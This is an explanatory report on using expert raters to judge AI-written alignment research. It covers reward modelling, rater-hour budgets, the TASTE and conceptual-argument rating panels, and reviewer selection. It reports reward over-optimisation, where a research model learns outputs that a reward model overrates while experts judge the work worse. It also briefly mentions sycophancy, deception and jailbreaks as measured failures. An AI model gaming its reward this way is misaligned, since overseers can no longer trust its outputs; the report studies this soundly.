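# Expert raters for AI-produced alignment research: how many there are, what they cost, and what research their time displaces

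## What expert ratings of AI-written alignment research are for

Alignment research is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Like other machine-learning researchers, alignment researchers produce proposals, code, experiment reports, papers and occasionally proofs. They also write arguments about what this evidence implies for the safety of a particular model. AI systems now write some of this material. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading plan in which AI agents take over a growing share of the work, beginning with code, experiments and evaluations, while people set the direction and judge the results.

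In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives two reasons why the judging matters so much to automation. Developers can train a model directly on the judgments, and even if they do not, knowing whether an AI did a job well lets them improve it by trial and error. He also points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work or experts who can give feedback. Those experts are the qualified raters in any rating scheme, meaning people whose judgments of alignment research meet a stated standard of competence. A research artifact is any item they rate, whether a short proposal or a full paper.

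### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some alignment work needs hardly any expert judgment. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

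A developer doesn't need a rating panel when a task is crisp enough. Public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten such failures, and used benchmark scores to judge whether each proposal worked. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cautions that evaluations of this kind are only proxies for real-world misalignment. Judging how well a proxy reflects real-world misalignment is itself a fuzzy task.

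That problem is worse in alignment than in research on making models more capable. A capabilities researcher trains a model, runs it on a benchmark and adjusts the training. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will do something harmful once deployed, but cannot safely deploy it to find out. The research therefore has to use proxies, and somebody has to judge how informative they are. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the part of alignment research that resembles ordinary empirical science, where researchers can keep correcting their ideas through experiments. He is less optimistic about what he calls conceptual research, where people have to rely mostly on thinking about the question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, built three benchmarks for AI performance on conceptual research.

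Work that looks crisp can also have fuzzy parts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent attacks a model to find its failures. The agent has to use judgment to choose which behaviours to look for, construct a situation that might bring them out, and interpret the transcript. Anyone planning a rating effort should therefore expect most artifacts to mix crisp and fuzzy parts. Software can check that the code runs and the numbers reproduce, so scarce experts should spend their time on the rest.

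Experts can disagree a great deal on that remainder. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) studied research proposals in general (the "alignment" in its title is with later publications). Experts compared model-written proposals with proposals derived from published papers. Over 60 pairs, the majority verdicts were 25 wins, 10 ties and 25 losses for the model, and the judges were unanimous only 5–12% of the time. The proposals may have been about equally good, or the judges may have wanted different things from a proposal. A rating panel cannot easily tell which, because fuzzy tasks have no answer key to check the ratings against.

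### How ratings become a training signal

Developers usually train models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they first applied to outputs simpler than research, such as summaries and chat replies.

The model in training (the research model) receives a prompt, say a question about how to detect deception, and writes several artifacts in response. A qualified rater reads two of them and records which is better. That record is a preference label. After collecting enough labels, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that reads an artifact and outputs a score. The standard way of fitting it assumes that the chance of an expert preferring artifact A to artifact B depends only on the gap between their scores:

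P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labels the experts recorded as probable as possible. If experts split evenly on a pair, the best fit is a gap of 0, and the rater-hours spent on that pair (a rater-hour is one hour of a qualified rater's working time) have produced no preference in either direction.

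In the last step, the research model writes new artifacts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. No expert reads these artifacts. The reward model is needed because training takes more judgments than experts could practically make. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a group of research ideas for each prompt, compares every idea with every other, and rewards each one by its share of wins. A group of eight ideas needs 28 comparisons for a single prompt at a single point in training.

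Tong and colleagues avoided expert raters even for the labels. They paired papers from the same field and period and labelled the one with significantly more citations as better, which produced 720,341 labelled pairs. A mid-sized open model trained on these pairs picked the more-cited paper 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7%. But citations reflect what other researchers found useful or fashionable, and they take time to accumulate. A plan that nobody has yet carried out has none, so labels for unpublished alignment proposals have to come from somewhere else.

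The closest worked example in alignment itself is Ye and Benton (2026), *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment on a given alignment proposal, using about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each plan and then scored it, instead of giving pairwise preferences.

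They first trained the research model directly on the expert's scores, without a reward model. This took on the order of 100,000 graded plans and raised the average expert score by 18 points. They then tried to get the same gain with less expert grading. Using Haiku 4.5 as the reward model, without any expert corrections, recovered 39% of the gain before over-optimisation set in. In over-optimisation, the standard failure of this method, the research model learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, so the reward keeps rising while the expert's opinion of the work falls. This began within a few hundred training steps in these experiments.

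The remedy is to collect more labels on what the research model has learned to write since the last batch. In their smaller successful run, Ye and Benton trained the reward model on 3,000 expert-graded plans and added 1,500 new ones every 250 steps. This achieved the full gain from direct training with about a tenth as many expert grades. The written critiques seem to have helped. In a parallel experiment on short stories, reward models trained only on scores were over-optimised within 200 steps every time, while those trained on full critiques held up much better. Raters who write down their reasons take longer per item but may still be better value.

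It is unclear how far this carries over to human raters. Ye and Benton used one AI model to grade thousands of plans from a single prompt, which they call a simplification, and they ran each method only once or twice. That model is probably more consistent than a panel of researchers with different backgrounds, so a human panel would probably need more labels for the same result. Even a reward model that fits its raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval of hard-to-judge research does not show that the research is correct.

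### Testing models and choosing what to act on

Developers also use ratings as a fixed test set, to measure how good a model is without training it on them. The number of ratings needed depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. With 100 independent comparisons, a model that guesses at random will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. That is enough to distinguish a good judge of research from random guessing, but not to rank two decent judges. Existing tests are about this size. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of how well models predict researchers' preferences between safety proposals, has 92 pairs. Training sets are much larger. Ye and Benton used thousands of expert grades, and Tong and colleagues trained on 720,341 pairs but used only 1,000 for their main test.

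A test needs fewer labels than training does, but they must be more accurate. One wrong label among thousands has little effect in training, and scattered errors partly cancel. In a test of 92 questions, each wrong label moves the result by about a percentage point, so it makes sense to have several raters label and discuss every question.

Research judgment can be tested without ratings. *TasteVal* (2026) gives an AI system research problems and uses a script to score what its experiments produce. Experts spent an average of 30 hours designing and implementing each of the eight tasks, or 240 hours in all, but scoring another model requires no expert reading. This only works for research whose outcome a script can measure, which leaves out most of the fuzzy work.

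The remaining use is choosing what to fund, since a laboratory whose agents write 500 proposals a month can fund only a few. Each rating informs a decision about one particular proposal, so next month's batch will need new ratings. Demand therefore grows with the volume of AI output and continues indefinitely, whereas a test set needs ratings only until it is built. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to end up roughly like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants, and they worry that a high volume of work will cause reviewers to miss more errors.

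The stakes per artifact are also higher. According to Baig and colleagues, the proposals that Anthropic's research fellowship presents to its fellows are for four-month projects by one or two people, with a compute budget of $15,000 a month. A bad choice can waste up to $60,000 of computing and eight person-months of labour. Three or four expert hours on each shortlisted proposal is little by comparison, but spending that long on each of several thousand training examples may not be feasible.

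### The budgeting identity

All of these uses draw on the same stock of expert time, and one piece of arithmetic covers them:

Rater-hours = artifacts × ratings per artifact × hours per rating

Cost = rater-hours × price

The plan is feasible only if qualified people can supply enough rater-hours over the life of the project. The supply is the number of qualified people willing to take part, times the hours each will give per week, times the number of weeks.

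Suppose a team wants three ratings for each of 100 proposals, and each rating takes two hours. That is 600 rater-hours, which would cost $60,000 at $100 an hour. The team has found ten qualified people who will each give five hours a week for ten weeks, or 500 hours in total. Even with a $100,000 grant, the team would be 100 hours short. It could settle for two ratings per proposal (400 hours needed) or run for twelve weeks (600 hours available). More money would help only if it drew extra hours from these ten people or brought in others who are equally qualified.

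The formula counts readings, and a preference label takes two of them, since a rater has to read both artifacts to prefer one. When a rater ranks several artifacts, though, the number of labels grows faster than the number of readings. Ranking three artifacts produces three pairwise labels, and ranking ten produces 45. Each artifact in a ranking of ten appears in nine of the pairs, so a rater who misreads one artifact can spoil nine labels. Budgets should therefore start from the number of readings, and a large number of labels from few readings deserves some suspicion.

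"Hours per rating" must also include all the time spent on reading, looking up unfamiliar prior work, writing comments, and any discussion with other raters. Time that does not grow with the number of artifacts, such as time spent training and screening raters, is added separately.

### Three costs of an hour

The "price" in the second line of the identity can mean three things, and plans for rating efforts go wrong when planners confuse them.

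The amount a rater receives determines whether a qualified person agrees to do the work. Baig and colleagues say they paid professional rates to the working safety researchers they recruited.

The client price is the hourly rate a buyer pays a labeling company, including the company's share for recruiting, screening and managing the raters. A team that buys ratings this way needs this figure for its budget, but can't infer the raters' pay from it. If a company charges $150 an hour and passes on $100, a researcher deciding whether to take the work is offered only the $100. A team that recruits directly avoids the markup but has to recruit and screen raters itself.

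The opportunity cost is the value of the best thing the rater would otherwise have done. A laboratory that asks its own senior staff to rate proposals for a day pays nothing beyond their salaries, but it loses a day of their research. For alignment, this may well be the largest of the three costs, because those best able to judge the research are mostly those who would otherwise be doing it. The opportunity cost also varies from hour to hour for the same person, because an evening of rating may displace rest or a consulting job instead of alignment research.

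These figures should not be added together, because the client price already includes the rater's pay. The client price determines whether the team can afford the plan. To decide whether the ratings are worth having, the team has to weigh the research its raters would otherwise have done.

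## Two rating panels that have been run

Two groups have published enough about their rating panels for readers to estimate what the ratings cost. The TASTE group had ten part-time raters, who worked about nine hours each and judged proposals for alignment experiments. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had raters judge arguments about philosophy and AI risk, with one person rating nearly every item.

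### How TASTE gathered its ratings

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that working researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer from each one a question that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when a benchmark shows strong defences against malicious instructions, yet new attacks keep succeeding in deployment. The same model then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering, mostly by AI models, cut these to three per question. The final set had 45 questions and 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each.

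The ten raters came from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, and from Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre. They had six months to four years of experience in technical AI safety and did the work between March and June 2026.

Four raters saw the three proposals for each question side by side. Each rater scored every proposal from 1 to 5, ranked the three with ties allowed, and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The rubric defined the scores by who might have had the idea. A typical language-model idea earned a 1, an idea that a research fellow might mention over lunch earned a 3, and one worthy of a full-time, experienced researcher earned a 5. A rater six months into the field was probably closer to the fellow than to the experienced researcher, and so had to recognise proposals better than their own.

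The four raters then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each rater revised their own scores. Each pair served as an independent check on the other, since it had read the same proposals but taken no part in the other's discussion. The agreement rates that Baig and colleagues report compare one rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other pair.

### What 90 rater-hours produced

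Each rater spent 90 minutes on solo rating and 60 minutes on discussion for every five questions. The 45 questions make nine such groups:

9 groups × 4 raters × 2.5 hours = 90 rater-hours

This comes to 40 minutes of combined rater time per proposal. Each rater spent about six minutes reading and scoring a proposal and another four discussing it. These figures look like scheduled session lengths, so the true times may differ somewhat, but the raters did nearly all their assigned work, recording 1,071 of a possible 1,080 overall scores.

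Baig and colleagues don't publish an hourly rate. At the $100 an hour used in the earlier example, the panel would have cost $9,000, which is less than one month's computing budget for a single fellowship project.

The 90 hours exclude the time spent recruiting ten researchers, writing and testing the rubric, and reading many draft proposals while tuning the system that generated them. They also exclude a smaller, earlier round of ratings, which the authors used to choose one of their filtering rules. Four of the ten raters also judged proposals for 24 further questions, which the authors left out of the benchmark because agreement was much lower. If all four rated every question at the usual pace, this took another 48 rater-hours, or about a third of the combined total of 138. The budget for a similar project should allow for some unusable ratings.

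Dividing 90 hours by the 92 pairs in the benchmark gives about one rater-hour per preference label, but this makes the method look more efficient than it is. A pair qualified only if a rater was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Gaps that large were rare because 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3. Only 19 pairs of proposals written for the same question qualified, which works out to nearly five rater-hours per pair.

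The authors got the rest by comparing scores that the same rater had given to proposals for different questions. This added 147 pairs and required no extra reading. Four proposals each appeared in 21 to 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so the authors capped each proposal at ten appearances. That left 92 pairs built from only 50 proposals, and each of the four still appears ten times. Without those four proposals, the benchmark would have 52 pairs, at about 1.7 rater-hours each.

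The labels also came from very few people. Each label is one rater's judgment. One rater supplied 38 of the 92, the top three together supplied 79, and four supplied none. The other raters served as discussion partners and independent checks, but a planner who recruits ten people cannot count on all ten to supply equal numbers of usable labels.

### How often the raters agreed

The table shows how often a rater's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair. Guessing would give 50%.

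| Rater's stated confidence | Solo rating | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Solo judgments agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Strong-confidence judgments after discussion agreed 68% of the time. Both steps were needed, since agreement after discussion was 49% without the confidence filter. The discussions also seem to have done more than average out two people's errors, since averaging the partners' solo scores produced only 57% agreement.

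The 68% figure rests on 58 preferences, so sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points in either direction, and the gap between 59% and 68% could be due to chance. One rater supplied 30 of the 58. That rater's agreement with others rose only from 59% for all solo preferences to 62% for the confident, discussed ones, so others don't necessarily agree more with a rater who often feels sure.

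Also requiring a two-point gap in scores raised agreement to 83%, but left only 18 pairs. The estimate for the full benchmark is 77%. Often no outside rater had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew one outside score for each proposal and checked which was higher. They think this slightly understates agreement, which was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Other checks were less favourable. When they imposed the cap by dropping pairs at random, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%, and it was about 70% on the 52 pairs without the four overused proposals. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside judgments disagreed with the benchmark's label.

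All of these higher figures describe cases that the authors selected for being clear. That is sensible for a gold set, meaning items with trusted labels for testing models or screening raters, because the builder can throw away the hard cases. A laboratory choosing which proposals to fund has to decide about every one of them. From a similar panel working at a similar speed, it should expect agreement much nearer 53% than 77%. (How accurate the individual raters are is a further question, because two people can agree on a wrong answer.)

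Baig and colleagues ran another comparison without either safeguard, so raters did not record their confidence or discuss their choices. Researchers compared AI-written proposals of about 500 words with paraphrased human ones, and with proposals from Opus 4.6 working without the elaborate prompting. In both comparisons, raters split about 50–50 between the two kinds of proposal. They also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the result is almost no evidence about which proposals were better. Baig and colleagues concluded that the raters needed more time and a discussion stage. That is plausible, but they didn't rerun the comparison with either change. They had also forced the proposals into a similar style, which may have hidden real differences.

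Short reading times may matter outside the benchmark too. In December 2025 the authors slipped two AI-written proposals into a real selection round for the fellowship. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other last, and no reviewer noticed that an AI had written them. The authors think a person who picks carefully from a model's output can find proposals that researchers reviewing for up to 30 minutes consider comparable to human work. They attribute this partly to the model's ability and partly to the limits of quick review.

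### Why the raters disagreed

The discussions were recorded, which makes it possible to ask how much of the disagreement more rater time would remove. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23%, raters had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.
- In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.
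- In 17%, one rater had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one rater did not know the relevant prior work.
- In 6%, both found the text confusing.
- In 5%, it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question.
- The remaining 19% had other causes.

Misreadings, gaps in background knowledge, confusing text and unclear instructions together account for 37%. A team could probably fix many of these with longer reading time, better editing and a clearer rubric. Different expectations and priorities account for 44%, and more reading won't remove those, because the raters understood the proposal and still disagreed. An AI model devised the categories and assigned the cases to them, so the percentages are approximate.

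The paper recommends that future projects match raters to their narrower specialities. This would probably produce better labels, but it makes the shortage of raters worse. The original human proposals came from three areas: keeping untrusted AI systems under control, deliberately building small examples of misaligned models, and supervising models more capable than their supervisors. Dividing ten raters among three areas leaves three or four for each, and TASTE used four per question.

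Models can't yet replace human raters. The best of the 19 that Baig and colleagues tested, Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, which is about the most that random guessing would get on a test this small. The 17-point gap to the human estimate probably overstates the difference in ability, because only the humans could discuss the proposals. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. It did well on pairs from different questions (69% when it could see the questions) and badly on pairs from the same question (31%), where it tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the rubric said to ignore this. Some of the remaining gap may therefore be easy to close.

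TASTE shows that a team with links to Anthropic could find ten people with at least six months of relevant experience who would each work about nine hours at professional rates. Baig and colleagues don't say how many people they approached or how many declined. AI safety researchers are also unusually easy to find at MATS and Constellation, so another team might find it harder to recruit ten. Nine hours spread over a few months is a small commitment, so TASTE doesn't show whether the same people would work a day a week for a year.

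### One main rater and 951 arguments

The Redwood team wanted ratings on questions with no accessible answer, such as whether a moral theory is correct. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of critiques for this purpose, because people who disagree about utilitarianism can often still agree that a particular objection to it is strong or that it misses the point. Each item in the dataset pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. The topics include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics.

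A rater scores the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The two most important are how central the attacked claim is to the position and how successfully the critique refutes that claim. Others cover correctness, clarity and padding, and the last is an overall score. The rubric is much more detailed than TASTE's. It is several pages long and gives worked examples of what particular scores mean.

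The first version contains 1,458 ratings of 951 critiques, most of which were rated only once. Emery Cooper, the lead author, rated 946 of the critiques. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130 and Linh Chi Nguyen 103. Two colleagues who are not authors, Lukas Gloor and Lukas Finnveden, rated 43 and 25. The people who designed the project did most of the rating themselves, so Cooper and colleagues describe no recruitment or screening. They also mention no pay.

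Rating a short text takes an estimated 5 to 15 minutes. At that pace, the 1,458 ratings would have taken about 120 to 365 hours in total, including roughly 80 to 235 hours of Cooper's time. Longer texts would raise these totals, as would time spent rechecking and discussing ratings.

To see how far one person's ratings could be trusted, the team chose 52 critiques at random and had four to six people rate each one independently. The raters then discussed their differences in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and updated their scores when an argument persuaded them. The 274 initial ratings would have taken 23 to 69 hours, and the meetings another 28 to 48 rater-hours if everyone attended throughout. Critiques were often only a paragraph long, but each took between one and a little over two rater-hours, compared with 40 minutes per proposal in TASTE.

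The raters ended in good agreement. The team's main measure was roughly the average difference between two sets of ratings on the 0–1 scales. By that measure, individual raters started 0.08 to 0.13 away from the panel's final average and ended 0.06 to 0.07 away, while GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. In the wider dataset, three colleagues differed from Cooper by 0.14 to 0.16, and GPT-5 differed from her by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same critiques. None of these numbers converts directly into TASTE's percentages.

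Cooper also rechecked most of her own ratings in the test before she saw anyone else's. This cut their distance from the final average from 0.12 to 0.08, which is most of the improvement that the meetings gave the group. Her own ratings are part of that average, so the comparison slightly favors her. She could see AI judges' ratings as she rechecked, but the team had the impression that these helped much less than looking again. A second look by the same expert takes far fewer hours than a meeting of six, so a team short of raters should probably try it first.

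When raters did disagree, it was usually because they had read the text differently. One item is an argument that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone defending such a policy must already have considered such an obvious objection, in which case repeating it adds little. This was one of three large disagreements that remained after the meetings.

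The two panels differ in too many other ways to show that experts agree about arguments and disagree about research proposals. The Redwood raters were mostly close colleagues who had written the rubric together, whereas TASTE's came from several programmes. Many of the critiques are also plainly bad, with an average overall score only a little above 0.3, and experts can usually agree that a bad argument is bad. Cooper and colleagues note that different raters might have produced different results.

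### What the ratings are used for

By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. It makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a score that Cooper and colleagues publish for leading AI models. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent with one another, and the remaining 20% comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory.

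Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that in the LMCA part a model rates each critique and is scored by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings contain some noise that no judge could predict, so even an ideal judge would score below 100. The Redwood team estimates this ceiling at about 85, based on the agreement between raters. For the whole index, they estimate a ceiling of 91. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

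Test sets like this become less useful as models improve. The Redwood team loosely expects models to start approaching LMCA's ceiling within about a year, and Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. The index will need new, harder items to stay useful, and experts will have to rate those too.

The ratings also have some value for training. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained a mid-sized open model to predict the expert ratings, using 343 critiques in each main run. If each critique needed one rating of 5 to 15 minutes, the labels for a run took only about 30 to 85 rater-hours. On critiques it had not seen, the trained model closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

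Much of the gain came from learning to give bad work low scores. In one test, the untrained model gave 29% of the worst AI-written critiques a score of 0.9 or higher, and the trained model gave none of them a score that high. This would help a laboratory sift hundreds of weak proposals, but it is weaker evidence that the model can choose between two good ones. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* does not use the judge as a reward model, and describes over-optimisation as a likely major challenge, as it was for Ye and Benton.

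The index depends on very few people. Cooper and colleagues report that Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and that Oesterheld rated those 16. Oesterheld also wrote most of the 407 decision theory questions, and Cooper checked every one. About 500 of the 682 ratings added since the first version were Cooper's, so the dataset grew mainly because one specialist kept rating, with very little of the growth coming from new raters.

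A single rater applies one standard throughout, needs no recruitment after the first day, and gets faster with practice. But a model trained on her ratings learns largely what one person thinks a good argument is, and the project would slow sharply if she moved on to something else. The most important question for a larger panel is whether comparable researchers would put as much time into rating for someone else's project. This rater may have spent several hundred hours, but she leads the project, so her example is weak evidence that others would do the same.

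## Deciding who is qualified to rate

A panel larger than TASTE's or Redwood's will attract applicants whom nobody on the team knows, so the team needs a way to choose among them. It can use credentials (degrees and job titles), track records (papers and past reviews), nominations from people it already trusts, or tests of the applicants' judgment.

### Credentials

Degrees and job titles are quick to check, but neither seems to predict who reviews well. Much of the evidence comes from medicine. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal about their backgrounds and compared the answers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews they wrote over four years. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a grant did not predict better reviews. A few other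 traits, such as working in a university hospital, predicted slightly better reviews. A model combining every trait had an area under the curve of 0.52 to 0.53, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen better review above a randomly chosen worse one 52 to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Earlier studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise found no advantage in seniority either. In one from 1983, reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders had the lowest proportion of good reviews and declined to review most often. In another, being under 40 and training in epidemiology or statistics were the two traits that predicted review quality, but they explained only 2% of its variance.

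Rank didn't distinguish good reviewers from better ones within a group of experienced doctors, but this doesn't mean that anyone can review. The emergency-medicine journal stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, and its editors rated only 7% of the reviews in the study unsatisfactory. A doctorate may still be useful for telling people who have done research from people who have not.

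A team that requires a doctorate will admit someone whose thesis was in an unrelated branch of computer science and reject an engineer who has spent four years on a safety team. Requiring seniority probably loses more good raters than it gains. At the ALMA radio observatory, applicants for telescope time review one another's proposals. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that reviews by students and postdocs received about the same quality ratings as those by senior researchers.

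### Track record

The large machine-learning conferences mostly go by publications and past reviewing, which they can check from an online profile. Their current or recent rules for reviewers are:

- **ICLR 2027:** ICLR counts an author as qualified after one accepted paper at any venue on its list, which includes the main conferences in computer vision, language processing and robotics.
- **ICML 2026:** ICML asks for research experience equivalent to a second-year graduate student's, and for at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author.
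- **NeurIPS 2025, for people who nominate themselves:** Pascanu, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-nomination for reviewing at NeurIPS 2025*, give five criteria, of which applicants should ideally meet several. They are a relevant PhD, two first-author papers in the past five years, ten citations to first-author papers, reviewing for a listed venue at least twice in a row, and authorship of four peer-reviewed papers. People with unusual backgrounds can make their case in a text box.

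The standard is much higher for area chairs, who oversee reviewers. ICML expects them to have the seniority of an assistant professor or an industry equivalent. The NeurIPS criteria include five papers as last author (usually the senior position) in five years. Promising ratings from "senior researchers" implies a standard closer to this one, which far fewer people meet.

These thresholds partly reflect how many reviewers a conference needs. ICML warns that its chairs may broaden the criteria once they see who has registered. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, but its organisers worry that early-career researchers may miss common mistakes in experimental design. Requiring one accepted paper is therefore a compromise between the kind of reviewers ICLR would like and the number it needs to cover its submissions.

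The compromise suits alignment research poorly. A vision researcher with one co-authored paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference, qualifies for ICLR even if they have never read an alignment proposal. The rule also excludes decision theorists who publish only in philosophy journals, although the Redwood team's questions call for their training. ICLR's organisers concede that their policy constrains established interdisciplinary researchers. They also expect some qualified researchers to exploit the rule by offering to put their names on work they had no part in. If a rating project pays well, its organisers should likewise expect applicants to exaggerate their records.

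Publication records also don't show how much effort a rater will put in. In 2025, CVPR required every qualified author to review and rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers whose authors had written "highly irresponsible" reviews, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*.

If good reviewing is a lasting trait, a record of good reviews would be more relevant than a list of papers. García-Doval (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, pointed out that editors assume this whenever they return to reviewers who did well before, and asked Callaham and Tercier to check it in their data. A rating project can check it by continuing to score its raters after hiring them. Callaham and Tercier recommend that all but the smallest journals score their reviewers in this way, because they found nothing in a reviewer's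 background that could replace those scores.

### Nomination by peers

Nomination takes a trusted researcher a few minutes and can find people whom a publication rule misses, such as a junior colleague whom others often ask for comments on drafts. Conferences use it alongside other criteria. In 2020, ICML's organisers would invite someone whom a meta-reviewer (the older name for an area chair) personally recommended. People can nominate others on ICLR's 2026 form, but it also has questions about how many papers the nominee has published at the main conferences and when they last reviewed.

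One study in Callaham and Tercier's summary is weak evidence that reviewers the editor knows personally write better reviews. Reviewers who were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who had written the manuscript had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for reviewers with none of these characteristics. However, only 4% of the reviewers had all four, and only three editors rated the reviews. The editors may also have favored reviews by people they knew.

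Nomination excludes capable people whom nobody in the network has met. It also tends to bring in people who think alike. Raters who share a view of which research matters will agree more often, and a planner could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

### Tests of judgment

Labeling companies test their applicants, but briefly. In its *Life, Physical & Social Science Expert* listing, Mercor asks for a graduate degree and research experience, and says that where applicants trained matters less than whether they designed studies and interpreted the data themselves. The application and an AI-run interview together take about 20 minutes. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, describes the interviewer as a voice agent that goes through the applicant's resume, asks about specific skills and follows up on the answers. Applicants can retake the interview up to three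 times, and a pass counts towards other compatible roles. Some roles also require a written exercise in which applicants analyse AI responses using a rubric.

The 20-minute interview is cheap enough to use on hundreds of thousands of people. But a TASTE rater needed about six minutes to read and score one short proposal, so an interview could cover three proposals and leave no time for questions. The interview can probably establish that someone has done research and can explain it. It may also pass people who talk well about research but choose badly between proposals. The written exercises look more useful for catching them. Mercor also says it cannot support people on H-1B visas or STEM OPT, the US work permission for foreign science graduates. That excludes many machine-learning researchers for reasons unrelated to their judgment.

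A longer test has worked at a conference. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested master's and junior PhD students, most of whom would have failed ICML's usual filters, by asking each to review one unpublished paper. Of the 187 students assigned a paper, 134 submitted a review. The papers' authors, the research team and an outside expert judged the reviews, and the 52 students whose reviews impressed everyone who read them joined ICML's reviewer pool. Meta-reviewers later gave the novices' reviews an average rating of 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.08 for the main pool.

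Selection may not be the only reason the novices did well. They also had a senior contact, example materials, extra reminders and requests to fix common problems in their first drafts. Other attempts to train reviewers have mostly been disappointing. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes earlier trials in which neither written feedback nor workshops improved reviews. That makes selection the likelier explanation, but ICML's mentors commented on reviews that the novices were about to finalise, which could easily have helped more than the training in those trials.

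The novices also wrote much longer reviews, at about 4,800 characters compared with 2,900. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) cites a study at NeurIPS which found that people rate longer reviews higher even when the information is the same.

Stelmakh and colleagues removed the students' numerical scores before judging the reviews, so they selected for the quality of the written argument. This leaves a further gap for a panel that produces preference labels, because a reward model trained on preferences learns from the verdicts, and someone can write a thoughtful review that reaches the wrong verdict.

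### Checking consistency without an answer key

A team with no trusted labels can still find out whether an applicant's scores carry any information. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, takes its name from the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau. It requires each judge to score a set of items and later score the same items again:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

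For n items that one judge scores r times each:

discrimination = r × sum over items of (item's average − overall average)² / (n − 1)

inconsistency = sum over all scores of (score − item's average)² / (n × (r − 1))

Discrimination is how much a judge's scores vary between different items, and inconsistency is how much the judge's scores for the same item vary from one occasion to another.

Suppose two raters score four proposals twice each on a five-point scale. Rater A gives the proposals 2 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 5, and 1 and 2. A's discrimination is 5 and inconsistency is 0.25, and dividing the first by the second gives an index of 20. Rater B gives 3 and 2, 3 and 3, 3 and 4, and 2 and 3. B's scores differ about as much between readings of one proposal as they do between proposals, so B's index is only 1.2. A rater scoring at random would average an index of around 1 over a long enough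 test. The index can vary widely by chance with only four proposals, so a real test would need more.

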